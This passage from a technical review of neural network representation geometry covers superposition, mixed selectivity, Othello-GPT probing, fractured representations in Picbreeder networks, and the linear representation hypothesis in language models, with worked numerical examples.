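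These results assume that an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, and they show only that a good arrangement of those directions exists. Small networks trained on artificial sparse features learn superposition, but that doesn't establish how close a language model comes to these limits. A layer also has too few neurons to read trillions of features separately, even if each one is linearly readable.

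### Four conditions and two jobs

The arrangement of *combinations* of features also matters, because an arrangement that helps a network generalize can prevent it from drawing other distinctions. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* illustrates this with coloured shapes, and a version of this example with adjustable mixing shows the trade-off.

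Let x be +1 for a circle and −1 for a triangle, and let y be +1 for red and −1 for blue. Each object's activation is (x, y, c·x·y), where c controls how much the code mixes shape with colour. A red circle is (1, 1, c), a red triangle (−1, 1, −c), a blue circle (1, −1, −c) and a blue triangle (−1, −1, c).

When c is 0, the four points form a square. A probe trained to tell red circles from red triangles will use the x coordinate, so it will work equally well on blue shapes, even if none were in its training data. But no linear probe can separate the cases in which x equals y, the red circle and the blue triangle, from the other two. Its weighted sum would have to be above some threshold for both of them and below it for the other two. On this square, the two sums in each pair add up to zero, so the threshold would have to be both below zero and above zero. At best, a linear probe gets three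 of the four cases right.

With c above 0, the mixed coordinate solves this problem. It is +c when x equals y and −c when it doesn't, so a probe can read the answer with a margin of c. The drawback appears when a probe learns shape from red examples only. A standard classifier puts its boundary halfway between the two red points, which means weighting the coordinates by (1, 0, c). Its score is then

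$$\text{red: }x+c\cdot cx=x(1+c^2)\qquad\qquad \text{blue: }x-c\cdot cx=x(1-c^2)$$

The mixed coordinate is a useful extra clue about shape when the shape is red, but it indicates the wrong shape when the shape is blue. At c = 1, the misleading clue from a blue shape completely cancels the correct one.

Without noise, both readings would be perfectly accurate for any c between 0 and 1. The trade-off is in how much noise each can tolerate. The accuracies below assume that the probes have learned the weights just described and that each coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3.

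| Mixing c | Margin for "x equals y" | Shape score on blue | Accuracy for "x equals y" (mixed coordinate) | Accuracy for shape on blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 80% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 95% | 99% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 99% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | over 99.9% | 50% |

At c = 0.5 both readings are good, because the transferred score depends on c² and falls slowly at first, so a moderate amount of mixing lowers it only a little.

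Even at c = 1, the x coordinate still carries the same information about shape, and a probe trained on all four shapes would use it to classify shapes of both colours correctly. But the mixing prevents a probe from learning the right rule from red shapes alone. A probe can therefore fail to transfer even when the network has a common code for shape, because the training examples may not have separated that code from the rest.

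Extra dimensions can soften the trade-off. Suppose four coordinates carry x, each with its own noise, four others carry y, and one carries the mixture. With c = 1, the shape score rises from 2 to 5 on red and from 0 to 3 on blue. The margin for "x equals y" is still 1, and both accuracies are above 99.9%. But unrelated features can then use the additional coordinates only by sharing them, which causes some interference. Using extra dimensions to get both separation and generalization therefore leaves less room for storing more features in superposition.

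### Evidence from brains

Neuroscientists have measured both sides of this trade-off. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) studied neurons in the prefrontal cortex that respond to mixtures of aspects of a task, a property called mixed selectivity. Non-linear mixing, such as the x·y coordinate, lets a linear readout make more distinctions, but linear mixing does not. For example, if one neuron responds to x + y and another to x − y, the four points still form a square, only rotated.

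It is unsettled how much non-linear mixing the brain does. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited non-linear selectivity in both areas. Non-linear mixing may also have a different purpose, since *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that it makes codes more reliable even without a linear readout.

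*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a brain could combine the two advantages. Two monkeys learned whether to release or hold a button for each of four images, and which images led to a reward. Every 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images switched without warning between two sets, or contexts. After seeing the change on one or more images, the monkeys performed above chance on images they had not yet seen under the new rules, so they had apparently learned each context as a whole.

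Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas under eight conditions (four images in two contexts), and measured cross-condition generalization and shattering dimensionality. Cross-condition generalization is how well a linear decoder trained on some conditions works on others, as when a shape probe is trained on red objects and tested on blue ones. Shattering dimensionality is the average accuracy of linear decoders over all 35 ways to split the eight conditions into two equal groups, including arbitrary splits such as "x equals y".

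Just before an image appeared, decoders for context and for reward transferred to new conditions in all three areas. Shattering dimensionality was between 0.70 and 0.75. For comparison, the researchers generated artificial data with the eight conditions at the corners of a box, the three-variable version of the square, and adjusted it to match the measured transfer. The box always had a lower shattering dimensionality than the recordings. The brain's arrangement was more like a distorted box, comparable to the middle rows of the table.

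The arrangement also changed within a single trial. After the image appeared, a decoder could still identify the context from activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but a decoder trained on some conditions no longer performed above chance on others. An ordinary probe would have missed this change because it tests only whether the context can be decoded.

Bernardi and colleagues also found that when the monkeys made mistakes, the context decoders' transfer accuracy was about 7 to 11 percentage points lower. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by an estimated 5 to 7 points, almost as much, but these estimates were much less certain and the drops were not statistically significant. The recordings link mistakes to worse transfer, but they are weak evidence that behaviour depends on how the information is arranged and not just on whether it is present, because ordinary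 decoding may have worsened too. They also can't show what caused the mistakes.

Bernardi and colleagues found a similar pattern in an artificial network trained to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as small or large. There are 35 ways to split eight digits into two equal groups, and linear decoders could read all of them from the network's last hidden layer, which had 100 units, with an average accuracy of 96%. Only the two trained splits transferred to new digits. Training for two outputs was enough to create a regular arrangement while keeping the other splits readable. However, eight conditions leave a lot of spare room in 100 dimensions, and a language model that stores many features in superposition has less.

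Other work suggests that learning can create this structure and that intervention can disturb it. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, neurons that distinguished the two contexts for one set of stimuli did not at first distinguish them for another set. After learning, their preferences correlated across the two sets (r = 0.37), and a context decoder trained on one set also worked on the other. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* reports that stimulation increased the dimensionality of cortical activity and reduced transfer, the direction the four-point example predicts.

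Transfer can also reverse. In the example, this happens when c is greater than 1, because the score on blue shapes becomes negative and the probe labels every circle a triangle. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* describes a decoder trained to distinguish left from right using activity related to a person's own position on a screen. It was 73% accurate for the position of the prey the person had chosen and 32% accurate for the prey they had not. Guessing would give 50%, so the second result means the code carried over with its sign flipped. Accuracy below chance can therefore be evidence of shared structure, which accuracy at chance usually doesn't provide.

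### Telling individual items apart

In *Bound by semanticity*, Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) examine a different kind of separation. They ask whether a system that treats similar items alike can still tell them apart. In their generalization task, the system sees two items and a probe, and has to choose which item is closer to the probe. In the identification task, the probe is identical to one of the items, and the system has to pick that one.

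They assume that the system registers two items as similar if they are within a certain distance of each other, and otherwise registers nothing. Let b be the share of all possible items that fall within that distance of a given probe. The results follow from simple counting.

In the identification task, the matching item is always within range. The other item is also within range with probability b, and then the system can only guess, so it is right with probability 1 − b/2. In the generalization task, the system is certain to be right if exactly one of the two items is in range, which happens with probability 2b(1 − b). Otherwise it guesses. So

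$$p_{\text{identify}}=1-\frac b2,\qquad p_{\text{generalize}}=\frac12+b-b^2$$

With a very small range, identification is perfect but generalization is at chance. At a range of b = 0.1, identification is 95% accurate and generalization is 59% accurate. Generalization peaks at b = 0.5, where both are 75% accurate, and a wider range makes both worse.

Identification becomes much less accurate as the number of items grows. With n items, accuracy is (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ)/(nb), or about 1/(nb) when n is large. At b = 0.5, it drops from 75% for two items to 47% for four and 20% for ten. Nurisso and colleagues propose this as one reason both people and large networks have trouble processing many objects at once.

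Nurisso and colleagues describe the curve that links the two accuracies as universal, and it is the same for any space in which all regions are equally crowded. Uneven crowding lowers generalization further. But the curve depends on treating similarity as all-or-nothing. They also derive formulas for similarity that fades gradually with distance around a circle. At b = 0.5, these give about 85% for identification and 80% for generalization, both above the limit they call universal. With unlimited precision and a similarity function that falls off steeply enough, both accuracies could approach 100%. The trade-off comes from limited precision, and its size depends on the code.

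Their best evidence from a realistic network comes from an image classifier they trained on bird photographs. The more they rewarded it for judging which species were evolutionarily close, the worse it became at identifying individual species. They also asked three small language models which of two people was born closer to a given year, and the models did worse when that year was far from both birth years. This result is consistent with a limited range of similarity, but the test didn't measure identification, so it isn't direct evidence for the trade-off in language models. Arithmetic mistakes might also explain the result.

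The theory also leaves out codes with separable parts, a limitation that Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge. This omission is important because such a code can both identify an item and generalize about it, as long as there is only one item. In the example of the coloured shapes, the four shapes are at the corners of a square when c = 0, so a linear probe can easily pick out any one of them, and the rule for shape still transfers fully between colours.

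The difficulty returns when the network adds the activations of two items. A red circle and a blue triangle give (0, 0, 2c), while a red triangle and a blue circle give (0, 0, −2c). At c = 0 the sums are identical, so they don't show which colour belongs to which shape. This is the binding problem that Smolensky solved by multiplication, and x·y is a one-number version of his product. The mixed coordinate preserves the pairing of colour and shape, but it also makes it harder to learn shape from red examples.

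## Experiments on small networks whose right answer is known

To learn how training arranges features, researchers often start with small tasks they built themselves. Because they made the data, they know which variables a good network should represent and can look for them in the activations. Nobody has a complete list of these variables for a language model, so when a researcher finds no representation of a concept, the model may lack one or the search may have missed it.

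### When training produces superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks to copy a list of n numbers after squeezing it into m dimensions, with m smaller than n. Each number stands for the strength of one feature. The network computes

$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$$

W is a grid of learned weights with one column per feature, and this column is the feature's direction. Multiplying by W adds up the directions of the active features, each times its strength, and multiplying by W<sup>⊤</sup> reads every feature back along its own direction. The network then adds a learned constant b to each reading, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Training minimises

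$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

where I<sub>i</sub> is the importance of feature i, which sets how much an error on it counts.

One experiment had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network gave perpendicular directions to the most important ones and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At high sparsity, all the features were in superposition. A network without the ReLU learned the same solution at every level of sparsity.

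A case with two features and one dimension shows why. Suppose the features' directions are +1 and −1. If the first feature has strength 0.8 and the second is inactive, the readings are 0.8 and −0.8, and ReLU turns the false −0.8 into the correct 0. The network makes errors only when both features are active. If each is independently active with probability p, at a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected squared error is p²/3. Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing the average for the other gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. Storing both is therefore better whenever p is below 4/7, and at p = 0.1 its error is about a ninth as large. If errors on the second feature count only a tenth as much, storing both is better only when p is below 0.16. Rare features can thus share a dimension with little error, but unimportant ones have to be rarer still to be worth storing.

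*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes how the directions can form a regular polygon when there are two dimensions. In a pentagon, each feature overlaps with its two neighbours by 0.31 and with the other two by −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a negative b can remove the small positive ones. The researchers made the features independent, so the polygon carries no information about how they are related. A regular shape in a network's activations can therefore be a side effect of fitting many features into few dimensions.

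The formula is still in use. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that different experiments with many sparse features keep producing similar weights. These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition, and that it does so when features are rare. But they can't identify a language model's features, because the researchers chose the small network's features in advance.

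### Data that do not single out the factors

Suppose a network is trained only on pictures of objects that vary in size and brightness. Researchers call its representation disentangled if separate parts of it represent size and brightness. For years, many researchers hoped that networks could learn such representations without labels.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that this is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. For example, if size s and brightness c are independent and follow the same bell curve, then (s + c)/√2 and (s − c)/√2 are also independent and follow that curve. A network that used these two mixtures instead could produce the same pictures, each as often as before, so the pictures contain no evidence that size and brightness are the "real"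 factors.

Locatello and his co-authors also ran a large set of experiments, in which the methods produced the properties that their training objectives rewarded. But the researchers apparently couldn't identify the well-disentangled networks without labels, and better disentanglement did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed to learn later tasks. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree.

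Trained networks can still separate the factors people care about, but the proof implies that something besides unlabelled data is then responsible, such as the network's design or the outputs it is trained to produce. For example, Bernardi and colleagues' digit classifier arranged digits neatly by the two properties it was trained to output.

### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip each other's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) studied Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to continue lists of legal moves. The model received only the moves, but the researchers could work out the board position after each one and look for it in the activations.

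"Emergent World Representations" describes probes trained to label each square of an Othello board black, white or empty, using the activations of a model that predicts moves. Linear probes did poorly, while probes with an extra non-linear layer did well. Changing the activations to represent a different position also changed the moves the model predicted. The model seemed to represent the board non-linearly and to use that representation to predict moves.

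A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes then worked. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that their accuracy rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last three. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-tested the original model. With the colour labels, linear probes reached 74.5% accuracy and non-linear probes 89.2%. With the new labels, both kinds reached about 98.5%. The paper attributes the linear probe's 74.5% to the placement of the discs alone.

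The new labels help because a disc's colour is the product of two simpler values. Let m be +1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m·t is +1, which happens when m equals t. This has the same form as "x equals y" in the coloured-shapes example, where a linear probe could get at most three of the four cases right.

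A disc that stays black for the whole game switches between "mine" and "yours" with every move. A researcher looking for the concept "black" would therefore find a code that reverses each turn, while one looking for "mine" would find a single fixed direction. Whether the code counts as fluid depends on which concept the researcher is looking for. Li and colleagues knew the correct position at every move, but they missed the simpler code because they labelled the discs by colour.

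*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the investigation with seven kinds of language model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and also concluded that they learn the board.

### Sequences stored by size

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode features as directions. Its strong form covers every feature, so a single clear exception refutes it. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found such an exception in gated recurrent units, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps everything it needs in a single vector. The networks' task was to memorise and repeat a sequence.

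The smallest networks, with vectors of 48 or 64 numbers, recorded a token's position by the size of its contribution to the vector. In a simplified version, token A counts as +1 and B as −1, and the second token has half the weight of the first. The total is 1.5 for AA, 0.5 for AB, −0.5 for BA and −1.5 for BB. The sign of the total gives the first token, and subtracting that token's contribution leaves the second's. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion. No linear probe can read the second token directly, because it alternates between B and A as the total increases.

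Networks with 128 or more numbers learned a separate set of directions for each position, although the researchers found that these codes were also compatible with onion-like mechanisms. The strong hypothesis is therefore false for neural networks in general, but the clearest exception arose in smaller networks, where space was limited. A transformer keeps a vector for every position, so it probably has less need for an onion-like code. Researchers could also easily miss such a code, because most experiments that alter activations do so only along directions.

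### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

A network can produce the right output with a badly organised computation. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) proposed that conventional training tends to produce such networks. They call a representation fractured when the network handles one regularity in several unconnected places, and entangled when things that should vary independently interfere with each other. The ideal is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity appears once and independent things stay separate.

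Two tiny networks that draw a V illustrate fracture. Both use r, which is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and l, which is −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. One network computes k(r + l) and the other computes k₁r + k₂l. With every multiplier at 1, both draw the same V. Raising k to 1.1 makes both arms steeper, but raising k₁ to 1.1 makes only the right arm steeper, because the second network has no single place where it represents the V's symmetry.

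Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose some favourites. An evolutionary algorithm then copied the small networks that had drawn those images, changing both their weights and their wiring. Other visitors could continue from any published image. Users usually had no fixed target, and over many generations they found thousands of pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

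Each network takes the position of one pixel and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel draws the image. Plotting one neuron's activity at every pixel gives a picture of what that neuron does. Researchers can therefore see the network's entire output and every step that produces it, which is impossible for a language model.

Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved skull network into a standard layered network that performs the same computation. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained the network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After 100,000 steps, the new network drew practically the same skull.

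The two networks were very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's neurons showed irregular patchworks, and the two sides of the image did not match until the output layer. Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time and redrew the image.

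| Image | Evolved network | Network trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Skull | One weight opens the mouth, and another makes an eye wink | Distortions with no clear meaning, which usually break the symmetry |
| Butterfly | Recognisable changes that keep the wings symmetrical | Damage that often makes the wings differ |
| Apple | One weight swings the stem around the top of the apple | Changing the apple's size also changes its stem |

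The researchers say they chose the printed examples to show both kinds of network at their best, and they published the full set.

They attribute the difference to the order of learning. Symmetry appeared in the earlier images from which the skull evolved before anything resembling a face did, so later features were built on it. Gradient descent trained the network directly on the finished image, and nothing in that process favored learning the symmetry first.

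### Objections to the Picbreeder comparison

The trained network might be just as orderly as the evolved one, but along directions that don't line up with single neurons or weights. Kumar and colleagues looked at the main directions of variation in the trained network's activations and found slightly more order, but much less than in the evolved skull network. They also changed weights along random directions, and again the trained network's image broke up while the evolved one changed sensibly. These results make it less likely that the trained network has such a hidden order, though nobody can check every direction.

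The evolved networks also use unusual neurons, including some whose response is automatically symmetrical. But the trained copies had the same neurons available and were still disorganised, as were networks with only ordinary ReLU neurons.

More seriously, the comparison favours Picbreeder. Its users chose among altered copies, so a network was more likely to have descendants if small changes to it produced attractive pictures. Changing a network's weights and looking at the resulting picture therefore measures almost exactly what this process selected for. The evolved networks still show that a well-organised solution exists, but they aren't a neutral sample of what a different training method would produce.

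The most important objection for language models is that each of these networks learned a single image. Kumar and colleagues answer that the image is the network's entire behaviour, with each pixel as a separate input, so it is comparable to everything a language model can do. But the network trained on every pixel it would ever have to draw. It could fit the left and right sides separately without any penalty, and it had no data showing that other skulls are symmetrical. A language model has to predict text it has never seen, and the same regularities recur across millions of passages in its training data, so training somewhat favours a shared solution. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might unify the representation, but they left that experiment for later. They expect fracture to persist where data are scarce, such as at the frontiers of research.

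Their evidence from large models is mostly about behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. The researchers infer that GPT-3 had different procedures for adding different things, but it might have had one procedure and misread the question about animals. They also say that fracture could persist in a model that no longer makes such mistakes. The skull example shows this is possible, but it also means correct answers can never count strongly against the hypothesis.

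Othello-GPT is a better example because researchers examined its internal workings. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis in which the model updated its representation of the board with many narrow rules. One rule applied only when a player had just moved to A4 and discs occupied B4 and C4. The network stores the board in a regular, linear format but computes it with many separate rules, so a regular format is not evidence that the computation behind it is also regular.

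### Tests since 2025

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct independent test. The researchers changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. A network's score was the share of weights that passed. Networks thinned out by three standard methods scored zero on all three Picbreeder images. Networks scored above zero when the researchers repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others and retrained the rest. The number of layers that gave the highest score differed from image to image.

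Gradient descent can therefore reach somewhat more orderly solutions if the wiring suits the image. The score is a rough measure because a weight that has almost no effect also passes. Do and colleagues also report that the orderly features disappeared when one network had to fit three targets. This is slight evidence against the hope that more images would help, but three separate targets don't test well what would happen with a thousand images of skulls that share a common structure.

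In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026), who also co-wrote the original paper, tested whether the organisation has practical consequences. They took networks that already drew an image and retrained them on one part of it, such as the area around the skull's mouth. The training opened the mouth in small steps and then closed it again, for 30 cycles. The researchers measured how much the rest of the original image had deteriorated. The evolved networks deteriorated less than the conventionally trained ones on all four changes that suited their structure. When the change was an X painted on one side of the skull, every network deteriorated badly.

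Some control experiments suggest that a network's organisation itself affects how much it forgets. Adding spare neurons to an evolved network made it forget more. On one butterfly task, rewarding a conventionally trained network for left-right symmetry in its activations reduced forgetting by 47%, while rewarding top-bottom symmetry increased forgetting.

Still, the test mainly measures entanglement, so low forgetting can mean either that a network has unified two things or that it has kept them completely separate. The fractured V network above, for example, would pass perfectly because training on the right arm never affects k₂.

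In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, who include the same two authors, tried to produce better organisation directly. They trained a second network to compress the first one's activations and penalised the first for activations that the second could not reconstruct. Some butterfly networks trained this way had visibly more symmetrical neurons, but the result depended on the random starting weights.

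They also tried the method on a small transformer that learned division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic with 9,312 possible problems. They trained it on half the problems and tested it on the rest. With a standard penalty on large weights, the transformer took a median of 98,000 training steps to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen problems. Adding the best version of the new method reduced this to 8,000. Without the standard penalty, some versions of the method were unreliable, and one succeeded in only one of eight runs.

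This experiment is closer to a language model's situation, because the transformer had to learn one rule from many examples and apply it to new ones. It also limits the original hypothesis. The transformer trained without the new method eventually solved the unseen problems too, and its activations gradually became highly regular. Conventional gradient descent can produce an orderly representation when the data contain enough instances of the same rule, although it may take much longer.

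### From small networks to large ones

One small network can prove that a form of encoding is possible, and varying the task can show when it arises. Researchers can then look for the same conditions, such as rare features or too little space, in a large model, but they can't infer how common the encoding will be there. Csordás and colleagues' result changed when the network's internal state grew from 64 to 128 numbers, and language models use thousands.

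Even in a small task, the known answer covers only the data. Lehman and Stanley point out that a V drawn between −1 and 1 could equally be one piece of an endlessly repeating zigzag. A network built around either idea would be well organised, but changing one weight might alter the slope of the V in one network and the spacing of the zigzag in the other. The training data fit both ideas, so they can't determine which one a network should have learned.

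## Concepts as straight directions in language models

Researchers who study a language model have no list of the variables it should represent, so they choose a concept themselves. They label some texts, for instance as true or false, and look for a direction in the activations that separates the labels. They usually justify this with the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode features as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis without testing it.

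### How to find and test a direction

To look for a truth direction, a researcher runs the model on true statements ("Paris is in France") and false ones ("Paris is in Spain") and saves one activation for each, say at the last token of a middle layer. The simplest method is difference of means, which subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The main alternative is a probe that uses logistic regression to turn a weighted sum of the coordinates into a probability:

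$$P(\text{true})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here h is the activation. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to maximize the probability of the correct labels. The trained weights also define a direction.

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose that two true statements have the activations (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and two false ones have (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The second coordinate records the topic, which also shifts the first. The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). Classifying the statements along that direction, with a cut-off at zero, gets only half of them right. Logistic regression finds weights proportional to (1, −1), which cancel the topic's influence and get all four right. But the difference of means is better for editing. Adding it to the false statement at (1, 2) gives (3, 2), the true statement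 on the same topic, while adding a multiple of (1, −1) would also change the topic coordinate.

High accuracy on the training statements means little, because a probe with thousands of weights can separate a few hundred statements by chance. Researchers therefore test the probe on statements left out of training. Statements chosen at random from the same dataset are an easy test, since they often share a template with the training statements. A harder test is to train on statements about cities and test on statements about chemistry. Researchers also use control tasks with random labels, and they call the gap between accuracy on real and random labels selectivity.

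### From word analogies to truth, place and time

The idea became prominent in 2013, when Mikolov, Yih and Zweig reported regularities in the word vectors of an early language model. As Lee and colleagues recount, subtracting "queen" from "king" gave nearly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "man". A program could therefore answer "man is to woman as king is to what?" by computing woman − man + king and choosing the word with the most similar vector. The early success depended heavily on which relations the test included. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reportedly got 75% of such questions right, but its accuracy was below 30% on a larger set of analogies published in 2016.

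By 2023 researchers were looking for directions in the activations of much larger models. Marks and Tegmark reported a truth direction that year. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a simple linear probe could consistently tell true statements from false ones across topics and datasets. Gurnee and Tegmark found that linear probes could read the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books. These probes output numbers rather than a yes or no, and their performance levelled off about halfway through the model's layers.

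These results come from models such as LLaMA-2, which Meta released in 2023. Lee and colleagues warn that a result found in one model may not hold in another with different training data or a different design. Even within one model, the results of a probe for factual statements can reverse during a conversation.

### Three claims that go by the name "linear"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that "linear" can mean at least three things:

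- Changing the concept always moves the vector in the same direction, as from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman".
- A linear probe can read the concept.
- Adding a vector to an activation changes the concept in the model's output and leaves other concepts alone.

Some of the earlier examples show why evidence for one claim may not support another. In the simplified onion-like code, changing the second token from B to A always adds 1, yet no linear probe can read that token. With the coloured shapes at c = 1, a probe can read shape from the first coordinate, but the vector added by changing a triangle into a circle depends on colour. It is (2, 0, 2) for red shapes and (2, 0, −2) for blue ones, and these two vectors are at right angles. In the invented "bank" model, a probe could read the word's sense from a coordinate that the next layer did not use.

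Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that these claims concern different mathematical objects. A difference of means is a movement from one activation to another, while a probe's weights are a rule for turning an activation into a number. Doubling every activation doubles the difference of means, but the probe's weights must be halved to give the same output. In the truth example, the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Doubling only the first coordinate of every activation, and adjusting the weights to keep the probe's output for each statement the same, lowers the similarity to 0.45. A similarity score between a probe and a steering vector is therefore hard to interpret without a reason to measure angles in one particular way.

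### Why ordinary angles are arbitrary

Park and colleagues looked for such a reason in the last step of a language model, where it compares the final context vector λ with an output vector γ for each word:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y')}}$$

The vectors affect the model's predictions only through the products λ·γ. Very different arrangements of vectors can give the same products, as in an invented vocabulary of two English words and their French equivalents.

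| Word | Original vector | New vector | Score in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| roi | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| reine | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 |

The context vector is (2, −1) in the original version and (2, 1) in the new one. More generally, replacing every context vector (a, b) with (a, a + b) keeps all the scores the same. In the original version, changing male to female adds (1, 0) and changing English to French adds (1, 1), so the two directions have a similarity of 0.71. In the new version they are at right angles. Both versions make the same predictions, so the 0.71 is not evidence that gender and language are related in the model. The usual training objective depends only on the predicted probabilities, so it does not favour either version, although a penalty on large weights could.

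Park and colleagues solve this by measuring angles so that concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. They call such concepts causally separable. Gender and language are causally separable because a word can be male or female in either of two languages. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because the choice of one language constrains the other.

Finding this measure directly would require the directions of a huge number of concepts. Instead, they assume that if one picks a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French says little about whether it is male or female. This leads to a formula that they call a causal inner product:

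$$\langle u,v\rangle_C=u^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,v$$

Cov(γ) is a grid of numbers that records how much the coordinates of the output vectors vary across the vocabulary, and how much they vary together. For the original version of the four words, its inverse is

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&-4\\-4&8\end{pmatrix}$$

With this grid, the product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 0, so gender and language are perpendicular. The new version of the vocabulary has a different grid, but the product is still 0 because the covariance changes along with the coordinates. However, the assumption leaves one free number per dimension, so it allows more than one formula. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1.

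The same grid converts a direction for reading a concept into one for steering it. Multiplying the gender direction (1, 0) by the grid gives (4, −4). Adding a quarter of that to the original context gives (3, −2) and changes the four scores to 0, 3, 1 and 4. Each female word gains a point on its male counterpart, and each French word stays one point ahead of its English counterpart. Adding the reading direction (1, 0) instead would give scores of 0, 3, 2 and 5, which also makes French more likely.

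### Evidence from LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. For each concept, they left out one word pair at a time, averaged the differences between the two words' output vectors across the remaining pairs, and checked whether the left-out pair's difference pointed in the same direction. For 26 concepts, the left-out pairs matched the average much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part.

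The French-to-Spanish direction, which came only from word pairs, also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male-to-female direction did not. In another test, the model's most likely continuation of "Long live the" was "king". Adding enough of the male-to-female steering vector made "queen" the most likely continuation and moved "king" out of the top five. This steering result is weaker evidence of a shared direction than the left-out pairs and the Wikipedia passages. The researchers changed the vector from which the model directly computes its word scores, and adding a vector made from the differences between male and female words is almost bound to change those scores.

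Most of the 27 directions were also nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. But Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that this happens practically everywhere, even where it should not. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and rescaling by the covariance can make vectors nearly perpendicular even when they are unrelated to separable concepts. The exceptions are more informative. For example, the direction for capitalisation overlapped with those for most of the language pairs but not with French-to-Spanish, possibly because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules.

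The method also needs pairs of single words. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) note that truthfulness has no such pair and that one pair may fit several concepts. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a later paper by Park and others, extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal.

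A larger gap is that the theory covers only the final layer, while most experiments find that linear probes and steering work best in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, the 15th layer worked best. The theory therefore can't yet justify probing the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

### Strong and weak forms of the hypothesis

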